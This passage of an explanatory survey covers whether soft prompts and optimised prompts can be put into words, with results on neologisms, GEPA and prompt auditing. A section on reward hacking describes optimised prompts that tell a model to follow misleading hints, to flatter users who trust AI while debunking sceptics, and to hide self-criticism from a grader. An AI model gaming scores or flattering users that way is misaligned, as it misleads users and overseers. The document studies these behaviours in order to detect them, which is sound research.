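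Even 22 may be too high, because a text counted as a success if it contained the animal's name anywhere. One successful text for dogs asked for a sentence using the words "dog", "cat", "owner", "park" and "play". A reader who didn't already know the answer could not have inferred a love of dogs from it. Another successful text, for eagles, was a repetitive list of birds of prey.

### Words that models learn and define

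A soft prompt can be as short as one vector. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and train only that word's embedding. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and train the embedding on answers with a particular quality, such as being one sentence long or deliberately wrong. They then ask the model what the word means.

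The definitions can be good. Gemma defined the word trained on wrong answers as describing answers that lacked any understanding of the request, although training had never included a definition. To test the definitions, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the trained word with each one and measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's default behaviour and that of the training examples. On average over seven qualities, the trained words closed 92% of the gap, longer definitions 83%, and the first synonym the model suggested 25%.

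The averages combine very different results. For a word that made the model use "like" very often, the trained word closed the whole gap, but the definition closed only 32% of it. The definition for wrong answers overshot, at 127% of the gap.

The longer definitions are also only partly the model's own account. Gemma answered 12 questions about the word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies into an instruction. The questions included the phrase from training, so the word could also affect how Gemma replied. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the instruction for "like" on how often Gemma used the word in its replies. If so, the instruction described Gemma's behaviour rather than reporting a definition.

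Some synonyms worked without making sense to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word trained on one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the trained word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. These synonyms are a serious problem for any test that judges a description only by how well it works as a prompt, because "lack" passes that test even though a reader learns almost nothing from it.

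*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that a model asked about a learned word occasionally makes up other new words in its definition, and these would need defining too.

### Invented details and missing methods

Verbalisations often contain details unrelated to the prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues' general translator described the five-level film-review task as sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. It described a task about cause and effect as one about plot holes in a story. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, LARGO's best-fitting text for the owl data expressed deep admiration for cats. These mistakes are as fluent as the correct descriptions, so a reader can't detect them from the text alone.

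One way to check a description is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on real pairs of better and worse answers, selected to encourage flattery. A language model read each text that SALVE recovered and predicted five ways training on the data might change a model. Another model judged whether any prediction matched. The average success rate was 62%, while texts recovered from randomly selected pairs almost always scored near zero. The test is close to forward simulation, but allowing five guesses makes it easier, and no people took part. Even a useful text could contain invented details. For example, one contained a promise to give only compliments, but also a warning that it was judgmental about carbs.

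Another check is to repeat the procedure without the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* applies this check to prompts that detect objects in pictures. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects in each training image, and a second step condensed the descriptions into one instruction. Because a model can also describe the objects from the images alone, the researchers repeated both steps without the soft prompt and credited the soft prompt only with the difference between the two instructions' scores. A similar test of the translator would give it a random or mismatched soft prompt and measure how good its descriptions still looked.

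An accurate description of a prompt may still leave out how the prompt works. Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator can't describe which features the model uses to classify a text, because its training texts never mentioned them. If a prompt relied on a shortcut such as the word "sequel", the translator's training would still favour the official description of the task.

Kongsomjit and colleagues propose building new tasks out of smaller steps that the translator already recognises, such as counting how often a negative word appears, and training the translator to list those steps. This could teach it to describe methods if the soft prompts actually use the steps. But training a prompt on the combined task might produce a shortcut instead, and the translator would then learn to describe a method that the prompt doesn't use.

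## How much of a soft prompt's effect can words reproduce?

In 2026, two groups of researchers replaced a soft prompt's vectors with words, written by people in one case and by a model in the other. In both cases, the words had a much smaller effect than the vectors.

### Putting a trained model's skill into a prompt

Zhang and colleagues start with two versions of a model, before and after reinforcement learning. The later version, the teacher, is better at mathematics, programming or multi-step computer tasks. They collect the teacher's correct answers and train a soft prompt of 256 vectors that makes the earlier version, the student, more likely to write them. They then compute how much of the teacher's advantage the prompt recovers:

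$$R=100\times\frac{A_{S+P}-A_S}{A_T-A_S},$$

where $A_S$, $A_T$ and $A_{S+P}$ are the scores of the student, the teacher and the student with the prompt. On a benchmark of real software bugs, for example, one student fixed 24.9% alone and 45.7% with the prompt, while its teacher fixed 44.1%. The recovery is therefore 108%.

The prompt recovered at least 90% of the teacher's gain in 22 of 23 settings, and 88% in the other. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several saved prompts, chosen using the same benchmarks. In one setting, the student also received the teacher's predictions of where the bugs were. Even so, the prompt's vectors clearly produce a large and useful change in behaviour, so reproducing their effect in words is a demanding test.

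### Telling the model to check its work

To find out what such a prompt does, Zhang and colleagues studied their GPT-OSS mathematics prompt. They ran the teacher, the student and the student with the prompt on the same worked answers, and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. On 200 answers written by the teacher, the average KL divergence from the teacher was 0.225 for the student alone and 0.030 with the soft prompt. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap on these answers and 86.5% on answers written by the student, so the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers.

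The prompt mostly made question marks, "But" and "Check" more likely, and "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks less likely. Without the prompt, the student tended to state a result and move on, but with it the student questioned the result before moving on, as the teacher does.

The obvious English equivalent of the soft prompt is an instruction telling the model to check its work. Zhang and colleagues replaced the soft prompt with three written instructions and, separately, raised the model's reasoning-effort setting from medium to high.

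| What the student received | Share of the KL gap closed |
|---|---|
| The trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
| The same prompt early in training | 78% |
| The random tokens from which training started | 2% |
| An instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| A longer version that also asked for a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| A neutral instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
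| Higher reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The best instruction lowered the divergence only from 0.225 to about 0.220, no more than the random tokens did. The longer instruction, which called for more checking, did slightly worse.

### What three instructions can show

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not contain a message that words could express. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a sensible one-line summary of this prompt is no substitute for it, because they wrote the instructions themselves instead of searching for better ones as SALVE does.

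Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, notes that failing to get a behaviour from a model with one prompt doesn't show that every other prompt would fail. Nordby adds that some string of tokens with a similar effect to a soft prompt often exists in principle. Finding it could be very difficult, though. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that finding the best prompt made of tokens is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. A failed search would therefore be stronger evidence that no such text exists than a few failed guesses, but it wouldn't be proof.

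The measure also puts the instructions at a disadvantage, because KL divergence at every position scores how closely the student matches the teacher's phrasing as well as its reasoning. An instruction to check each result doesn't tell the student to write "But" instead of "However", or where to break a paragraph. The student might have checked more and solved more problems while still sounding unlike the teacher, but we can't tell because Zhang and colleagues report no task scores for the instructions. Giving the student a few of the teacher's worked solutions as ordinary text would be a fairer test of what words can do, since the solutions would also convey the phrasing.

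Alternatively, instructions in that position may have little effect on this student in general. Testing one with an obvious effect, such as "Answer in French", would show how far text there can change the student's predictions.

In a separate series of runs with shorter soft prompts, two vectors recovered 51% of the teacher's gain in accuracy, eight recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. Nordby proposes measuring how far a behaviour is from a model's normal one by the number of vectors needed. By that measure, the results suggest that much of the teacher's skill was close to what the student already did. But two vectors for GPT-OSS contain 5,760 numbers, so a short soft prompt need not correspond to a short sentence.

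### Distance is a poor guide here too

Zhang and colleagues compared soft prompts for six models and found that 84% to 100% of the vectors in each were still nearest to their starting token. Those tokens were random, so they would have taught a reader nothing about mathematics or programming and would not have helped anyone write a better instruction.

In five of the models, the vectors had turned far from their starting tokens, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34. The GPT-OSS vectors had hardly turned. Soft prompts for all six models still recovered at least 88% of their teachers' gains, so how far the vectors turned was a poor guide to how well the soft prompts worked.

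Patel and colleagues' distance differential might have done better because it also reflects changes in length, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. Even the small change in direction in GPT-OSS may matter. If a vector's length stays constant, a cosine similarity of 0.999 means that it moved by about 4.5% of its length, and each of the prompt's 256 vectors can move in a different direction.

Across the six models, the changes that training made to the prompt vectors were concentrated in fewer directions than shuffled or random changes would be. Nearest-token projection recovers each vector's starting point but discards the difference between the vector and that point, which is what training added to the prompt.

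### Which part of the text uses the prompt?

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes information between positions through attention. Each position assigns weights to the positions before it and takes in more from those with higher weights. A soft prompt could therefore affect an answer directly, or indirectly by changing how the model represents the question.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two routes by blocking attention to the mathematics prompt from some of the text. The prompt kept 80% of its effect on the KL divergence when only the answer could attend to it, 33% when only the question and other input could, and about 1% when nothing could. The first two figures add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. The prompt therefore acts mainly on the answer as the model writes it.

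Different parts of the answer also take different information from the prompt. In one early layer, the researchers replaced what each answer token took from the prompt with the average over all answer tokens. This cut the remaining effect from 80% to 28%.

Answer tokens can attend to written instructions too, so the model may not simply read an instruction once and then follow it. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on a written instruction, and their results therefore don't show that soft prompts differ in this way. The results also come from a single soft prompt, without confidence intervals.

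### A good description that owed little to the vectors

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* has the model write the instruction instead of having people guess at it. The task was to find objects in pictures from 20 datasets, which ranged from aerial photographs to X-rays. The researchers usually trained one to three vectors per dataset, using very few labelled pictures. They scored the results by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them.

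Asking the model what the vectors meant didn't work, because it usually treated them as the space character that training had started from. The researchers therefore had the model describe the training pictures and condense the descriptions into one instruction, a method they call Soft2Hard. They did this with the soft prompt in place and, as a control, without it. They then tested both instructions without the soft prompt.

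| What the model received | mAP |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

The instruction written with the soft prompt tied with the best method the researchers tested for searching for text prompts directly. It added 1.7 points, but the same recipe added 1.4 points without the soft prompt. Only 0.3 points, about 8% of the 3.9 points that the soft prompt itself added, can therefore have come from the soft prompt. Without this control, the instruction would seem to have captured 44% of the soft prompt's benefit.

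The instruction's score therefore mostly measures how well the model describes pictures it can see. The same doubt applies to any method that shows the model training examples while it describes a soft prompt.

Even the 0.3 points are uncertain. The soft prompt improved the instruction on ten datasets, by an average of 1.9 points, and made it worse on the other ten, by an average of 1.4. Scores also varied when the researchers retrained soft prompts with different random seeds, with a standard deviation that averaged 28% of the score. The instruction gained most on aerial pictures (4.1 points) and documents (2.6). The vectors may have had a real effect there, but each of those categories has only two datasets.

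The researchers also replaced each vector with its nearest text token. On six of eight datasets, the tokens kept about a third of the soft prompt's benefit, but on the other two they did worse than the object names alone. Over all eight, they kept about 24% of the benefit, which is more than nearest tokens kept in most of the earlier experiments with BERT. A comparison with arbitrary tokens would show how much of that 24% depends on the particular words.

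The vectors worked better than the instructions when moved to a newer Qwen model without retraining, although words might be expected to transfer better. The vectors scored higher on 18 of 20 datasets. The instructions averaged 9.3, slightly below the 9.9 that the newer model scored with object names alone, while the vectors averaged 10.7 or 11.6, depending on the comparison.

Simple tasks can be easier to put into words. In a small experiment without pictures, the researchers trained ten vectors to make a model add or multiply the numbers that followed, with no written instruction. The model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek when asked about the vectors alone, but it often named the right operation when numbers were attached. It couldn't have inferred the operation from the numbers, so it probably got it from the vectors. However, with the prompt for adding single digits, the model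 got 96% of sums right but often described its task as continuing a sequence.

### What vectors can do that tokens cannot

These experiments leave open whether better words exist. Theory partly answers this by showing that vectors can control a suitable model in ways that short strings of tokens can't.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, consider a model that always continues the same prompt in the same way. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, a one-token prompt can produce at most $V$ different outputs. They then design a transformer in which a one-vector prompt can produce any of the $V^N$ sequences of $N$ tokens. To get the sequence $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$, one uses the vector

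$$s=\left(\frac{Y_1-1}{V},\dots,\frac{Y_N-1}{V}\right).$$

With ten tokens numbered 1 to 10, the vector $(0.6, 0.1, 0.8)$ produces tokens 7, 2 and 9. One vector can select any of the 1,000 possible three-token sequences, while one token can select only ten outputs. A similar design lets one vector specify the response to every possible one-token input. There are $V^V$ ways to assign those responses, which is ten billion when $V = 10$.

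The proof depends on weights that Petrov and colleagues chose so that the model would look up its answers in the vector, which they acknowledge real models don't do. They also tested a real model, LLaMA-7B. Its 32,000 tokens gave 24,426 different continuations, while varying a single vector gave at least 46,812. So vectors can produce outputs that single tokens cannot, although longer strings of tokens might produce them too.

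Later results are broader. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that prefix tuning can make a single attention head with suitable fixed weights approximate any continuous function. They also bound the number of prefix vectors needed for a given precision. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that even random, untrained weights are enough for a large class of functions. Their soft prompt makes the network estimate a function's value by averaging known values and giving nearby ones more weight, which is a standard statistical method. This involves a trade-off between the size of the numbers in the vectors, the length of the prompt and the width of the network.

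A prompt like that would be hard to put into words because it is closer to a table of examples than to an instruction, and an accurate translation would have to reproduce the table.

Short text can't reproduce a soft prompt's effect on every task. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows $2^{160}$ prompts of ten tokens, but there are $2^{161}$ ways to answer 161 yes-or-no questions, so no ten-token prompt can produce some sets of answers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves a more general limit. But useful tasks are not arbitrary lists of answers, and a one-line instruction is enough to sort thousands of film reviews. Longer text can also do a great deal, since *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single specially built transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt of tokens.

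### Choosing among skills the model already has

Soft prompts for a given trained model have limits too. Petrov and colleagues show that adding a vector $s$ in front of the text cannot change the relative attention that a position in the same layer gives to the rest of the text. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ originally gave to position $j$, and $a_i$ is the share the new vector takes, the new attention is

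$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Suppose a word gives three other words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If the vector takes half, they get 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same proportions as before. The output of the attention head at that position changes from $t_i$ to

$$t'_i=a_i\,W_V s+(1-a_i)\,t_i,$$

where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix of the model. The vector therefore pushes the output in one direction, whatever the text says, and the text affects only how hard it pushes.

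This limit is strict only within one layer. The push changes the input to the next layer, where attention can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes changed attention patterns significantly in real language models, so we may learn little about a whole deep network from the one-layer result.

In small models, however, the limit had clear effects. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix got 0%. When they included four tasks in the original training, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two of those tasks, sorting the numbers and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a new kind of task, counting how often each number occurred.

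The number of trainable values doesn't explain that failure. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, reports that a method that adjusts the weights slightly, with exactly as many trainable values, reached 92% on the counting task. Petrov explains that the failure is compatible with the proof that vectors can approximate any function, because the proof uses a model whose attention to the text never needs to change. In an ordinary trained model, it may need to. These were toy problems, and Petrov leaves open how far the limits apply to large models.

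Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues reach a similar view through Bayesian statistics in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). They treat a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model now faces. The best possible prompt can get the model to perform some target tasks, but others require changing its weights.

If soft prompts for real models mainly select and combine existing skills, there is more reason to hope that words can reproduce their effect, because written instructions also work that way. The GPT-OSS mathematics prompt looks like such a case, because the student could already question a result and the vectors made it do so more often.

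But the prompt also seems to control when the student does this. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over their prefixes in nearly the same way for every input, so even a long prefix pushed in roughly one direction. The mathematics prompt, however, lost most of its remaining effect when every answer token received the same average push. A written equivalent might therefore have to specify which steps to doubt, which "check your work" doesn't do.

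## Does a trained prompt in plain English reveal what was learned?

Researchers can train a prompt in words from the start instead of translating trained vectors into words. In recent prompt optimisers, a language model writes a prompt and revises it based on how well it performs. The resulting prompt is fluent, unlike the token strings that AutoPrompt and PEZ find, but it may still fail to explain what the model does.

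### How GEPA revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe one of these optimisers in *GEPA*. Like iPrompt, it has a language model write the candidates, but it also shows that model what went wrong with earlier ones:

1. Start with a simple prompt, and divide the training examples into a feedback set and a comparison set.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates and run the model with it on a few feedback examples.
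3. Collect the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. Show this record to a language model and ask it to diagnose the failures and propose a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same examples. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on the comparison set.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

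In step 2, GEPA sometimes chooses a prompt that doesn't have the best average. Suppose prompt A gets the first three of four comparison examples right, B gets the first and fourth, and C gets only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every example. A is among the best on three examples and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. B stays in the search because it gets the fourth example right, which A doesn't.

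The prompts get much longer during training. In one system that searches for documents in two rounds, a one-line request for a search query became a page of advice, including a warning not to paraphrase the original question.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. They applied both methods to Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

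| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
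| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts per benchmark, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. But GRPO improved HotpotQA by only one point and made IFBench slightly worse, so a better-tuned GRPO run might have narrowed the gap.

The prompts also transferred well to another model. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. They therefore seem to work as ordinary language and not to depend on one model's quirks.

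### Prompts that describe how to cheat

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what its developers want. Reinforcement learning stores such a trick in the model's weights, where it is hard to find. GEPA leaves the weights alone, so the trick has to go into the prompt. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, they tested this in three environments with deliberate flaws:

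- **Hinted MMLU:** Half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model scored points for following it.
- **Targeted Sycophancy:** Simulated users described false or speculative ideas. The model scored points for agreeing with users who had trusted AI uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical ones.
- **Word Chain:** The model linked words through common phrases, as in "rock", "roll", "dice", and then criticised its own links. Another model graded the result, and admitting a flaw could lower the grade.

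The text of prompts that led to frequent cheating included the exploit in "a significant majority of cases". Models trained by reinforcement learning that cheated about as often mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy included instructions to check a user's history, debunk the ideas of sceptics and validate those of believers. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

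The comparison somewhat favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can cheat without first reasoning about it in writing. Models may mention an exploit more often when it requires planning, as exploits in programming tasks usually do.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete only the sentences about the exploit. With the edited prompt, the model being tested generally cheated less, scoring lower on the flawed measure and higher on what the researchers wanted. This is better evidence than the wording alone, because it shows that the deleted text affected the behaviour. They also developed a way to shorten the prompts by removing instructions that contribute nothing to the score, which leaves less to inspect.

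In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest some strategies may be hard to put into words. The gap narrowed when they showed GEPA sample answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, even without that model's reasoning. An optimiser can also miss a pattern that isn't visible in its examples, as when OPRO failed to recover a hidden love of animals from number sequences. A prompt may therefore contain everything prompt optimisation learned and still omit some of what reinforcement learning would learn from the same scores.

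The method can also miss behaviour that was present before training. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism before any training, so the optimiser didn't need to add an instruction to omit it, and the prompt did not necessarily mention the omission. Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task so that the model started out honest.

In a few cases, deleting the description of the exploit reduced the cheating but did not end it, because other sentences encouraged it indirectly. Some hints were fake scripts that appeared to grade the answer. Telling the model it was a "logic engine" for interacting with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse users' beliefs with pseudoscience. A careful reader might find these lines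 odd, but neither is an instruction to cheat.

Agrawal and colleagues produced a more extreme mismatch on purpose. They reversed GEPA's goal to search for prompts that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task or leaving out anything the model needed. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of trivia and a strict format. Every sentence in the prompt is easy to understand, but a reader would not predict the result, so the prompt would fail a test of forward simulation.

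### Do models use instructions as people read them?

A readable prompt explains behaviour only if the model uses the words roughly as a person would. Early evidence suggested that models often didn't. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for a task in which the model must decide whether one text implies another. Some asked the right question, some asked for a different task, some inserted an irrelevant sentence, and some added no words.

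The tests covered models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters. With a few training examples, models learned as fast with an irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. The examples could have taught them the task, but a model called T0++ also responded similarly to different instructions when it had no examples. It scored 78% both when the template asked whether we are "justified in saying" the second sentence and when it asked whether the text was grammatically correct. A model that judged grammar as asked would have scored 52.7%.

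The answer words mattered more than the instruction. With one smaller model and 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points.

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people also defaulted to the obvious task. With an irrelevant sentence about Middle English between the two texts, people scored 79% and GPT-4 scored 75%.

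Given misleading instructions, people generally did the task they were asked to do, while most of the models kept judging whether one text implied the other. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its results varied widely between prompts, and it never followed the instruction to judge whether two texts meant the same thing.

Among newer models, larger ones are generally much better at following instructions that conflict with the usual task. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option, reverse a sentiment label or double the answer to a sum. They then looked at questions that each model got right under the normal instruction. On one reading test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the correct option 95.7% of the time when told to pick a wrong one, compared with 4.2% for the largest,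 with 27 billion. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

Strong models can follow instructions they have reason to reject. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports tests in which five programming models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, received a wrong diagnosis of a bug. When asked to judge the diagnosis, the models mostly recognised that it was wrong, but they still made more errors when it came as an instruction.

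The words of a trained prompt are therefore a better guide to how a large current model will behave than they were for the models of 2021. But these experiments used short, direct instructions, so they don't show that every sentence in a page of optimised advice has an effect, or that the effect is the one a reader would expect.

### Where the advice comes from

Some of the advice in an optimised prompt may have little to do with the training data. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In some runs, they gave the optimiser wrong answers to learn from, which caused no significant loss of accuracy, although their tests could have missed small losses. They think optimisation usually adds general advice about format and method,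 and rarely anything learned from a particular question.

This can't be true of every optimised prompt, since the rule about sceptics and believers is hardly general advice. But an auditor shouldn't assume that a detailed instruction comes from the data. It may only reflect what the model that wrote it had learned about such tasks in earlier training.

That model's diagnosis can also be wrong. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that GEPA lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.8% to 13.5% when it started from a defective prompt. A method that labelled possible causes of failure and tested them separately reached 87.6% starting from the same prompt.

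To find out which advice helps, Gong and Wen (2026) examined individual revisions in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected logs from GEPA and two other optimisers, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. The main analysis used 2,095 revisions from one of the other optimisers, and 17,708 more gave a rougher check. For each feature of a prompt, they compared revisions that increased it with revisions that didn't:

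$$\hat\Delta=\bar Y_{\text{with}}-\bar Y_{\text{without}},\qquad \bar Y_{g}=\frac{\sum_{i\in g}w_iY_i}{\sum_{i\in g}w_i} .$$

Here $Y_i$ is the change in accuracy after revision $i$, and each $\bar Y_g$ is a weighted average over one group of revisions, either those that increased the feature or those that didn't. The weight $w_i$ is larger when the optimiser's choice was unlikely given the earlier prompt, which makes the two groups more comparable. Four differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

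| What the revision added | Type of task | Difference in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential | −6.0 |
| Advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |
| Phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

One of the inserted instructions began "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly". Most readers would expect this advice to help with mathematics, or at least do no harm.

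However, Gong and Wen found these associations in existing logs and did not test each feature by changing it alone. Optimisers often change several features at once, and they may add stern instructions after a prompt has begun to fail. The mathematics result also comes mostly from one of the two datasets, where the difference before weighting was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other. Researchers can therefore use the study to choose which instructions to test directly.

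### Deleting or changing a sentence

Melcer and colleagues directly tested one successful prompt for logic puzzles about who is lying. The right answer is occasionally "unknown", but Claude was usually wrong when it gave that answer. They removed each of the prompt's eight sections in turn, then tried each section alone, running every version five times.

The improvement came from the third section, which told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers, so it should never settle for "unknown" too soon. The claim is false, but it raised accuracy by discouraging an answer that was usually wrong. Melcer and colleagues traced the claim to a language model that graded the answers during training and had wrongly asserted that one puzzle had a definite solution. An auditor who read the section would correctly predict that the model avoids "unknown", but would be misled about the puzzles.

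The same test can support an inference about harmful behaviour. Let $B(P)$ be how often the model shows the behaviour with prompt $P$, and let $P_{-s}$ be the prompt without sentence $s$. The effect of the sentence is

$$\Delta_s=B(P)-B(P_{-s}) .$$

Both rates should come from the same inputs, which must include the cases the sentence is about, such as users who trust AI. As with faithfulness, accuracy is a poor substitute for $B$.

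Deleting one sentence at a time can miss a sentence's effect if another sentence has the same effect. Suppose a model flatters users in 80% of conversations, and two sentences in its prompt encourage this. Deleting either one might lower the rate only to 78%, while deleting both lowers it to 10%. Testing each sentence without the rest of the prompt, as Melcer and colleagues did with their sections, would show that both matter.

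Deleting a sentence also can't show that it works for the reason a reader would give. Removing the trivia might well restore GPT-5 Mini's accuracy, but that wouldn't explain how facts about honey had lowered it. To test the reader's explanation, an auditor has to edit the sentence and predict the result.

| Change to the sentence | Expected result if the model uses it as people read it |
|---|---|
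| Delete it | The behaviour becomes less common |
| Reverse its meaning | The behaviour reverses |
| Paraphrase it | Little changes |
| Replace it with an irrelevant sentence of similar length | About the same as deleting it |

An auditor could, for example, swap the instructions for sceptics and believers in the Targeted Sycophancy prompt. If the model then endorsed the sceptics' ideas and debunked the believers', the prompt would describe that behaviour well. If a paraphrase changed the behaviour as much as the swap did, the model would be responding to something other than the prompt's meaning.

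Finding nothing suspicious in a prompt doesn't reliably show that it is harmless. The auditor should first run the model without the prompt, since training doesn't reward a prompt for describing a trick that the model already uses. If the suspect behaviour is more common with the prompt but no sentence seems to account for it, the auditor can delete groups of sentences until the rate falls. In Targeted Sycophancy, this search could lead to a line about jargon.
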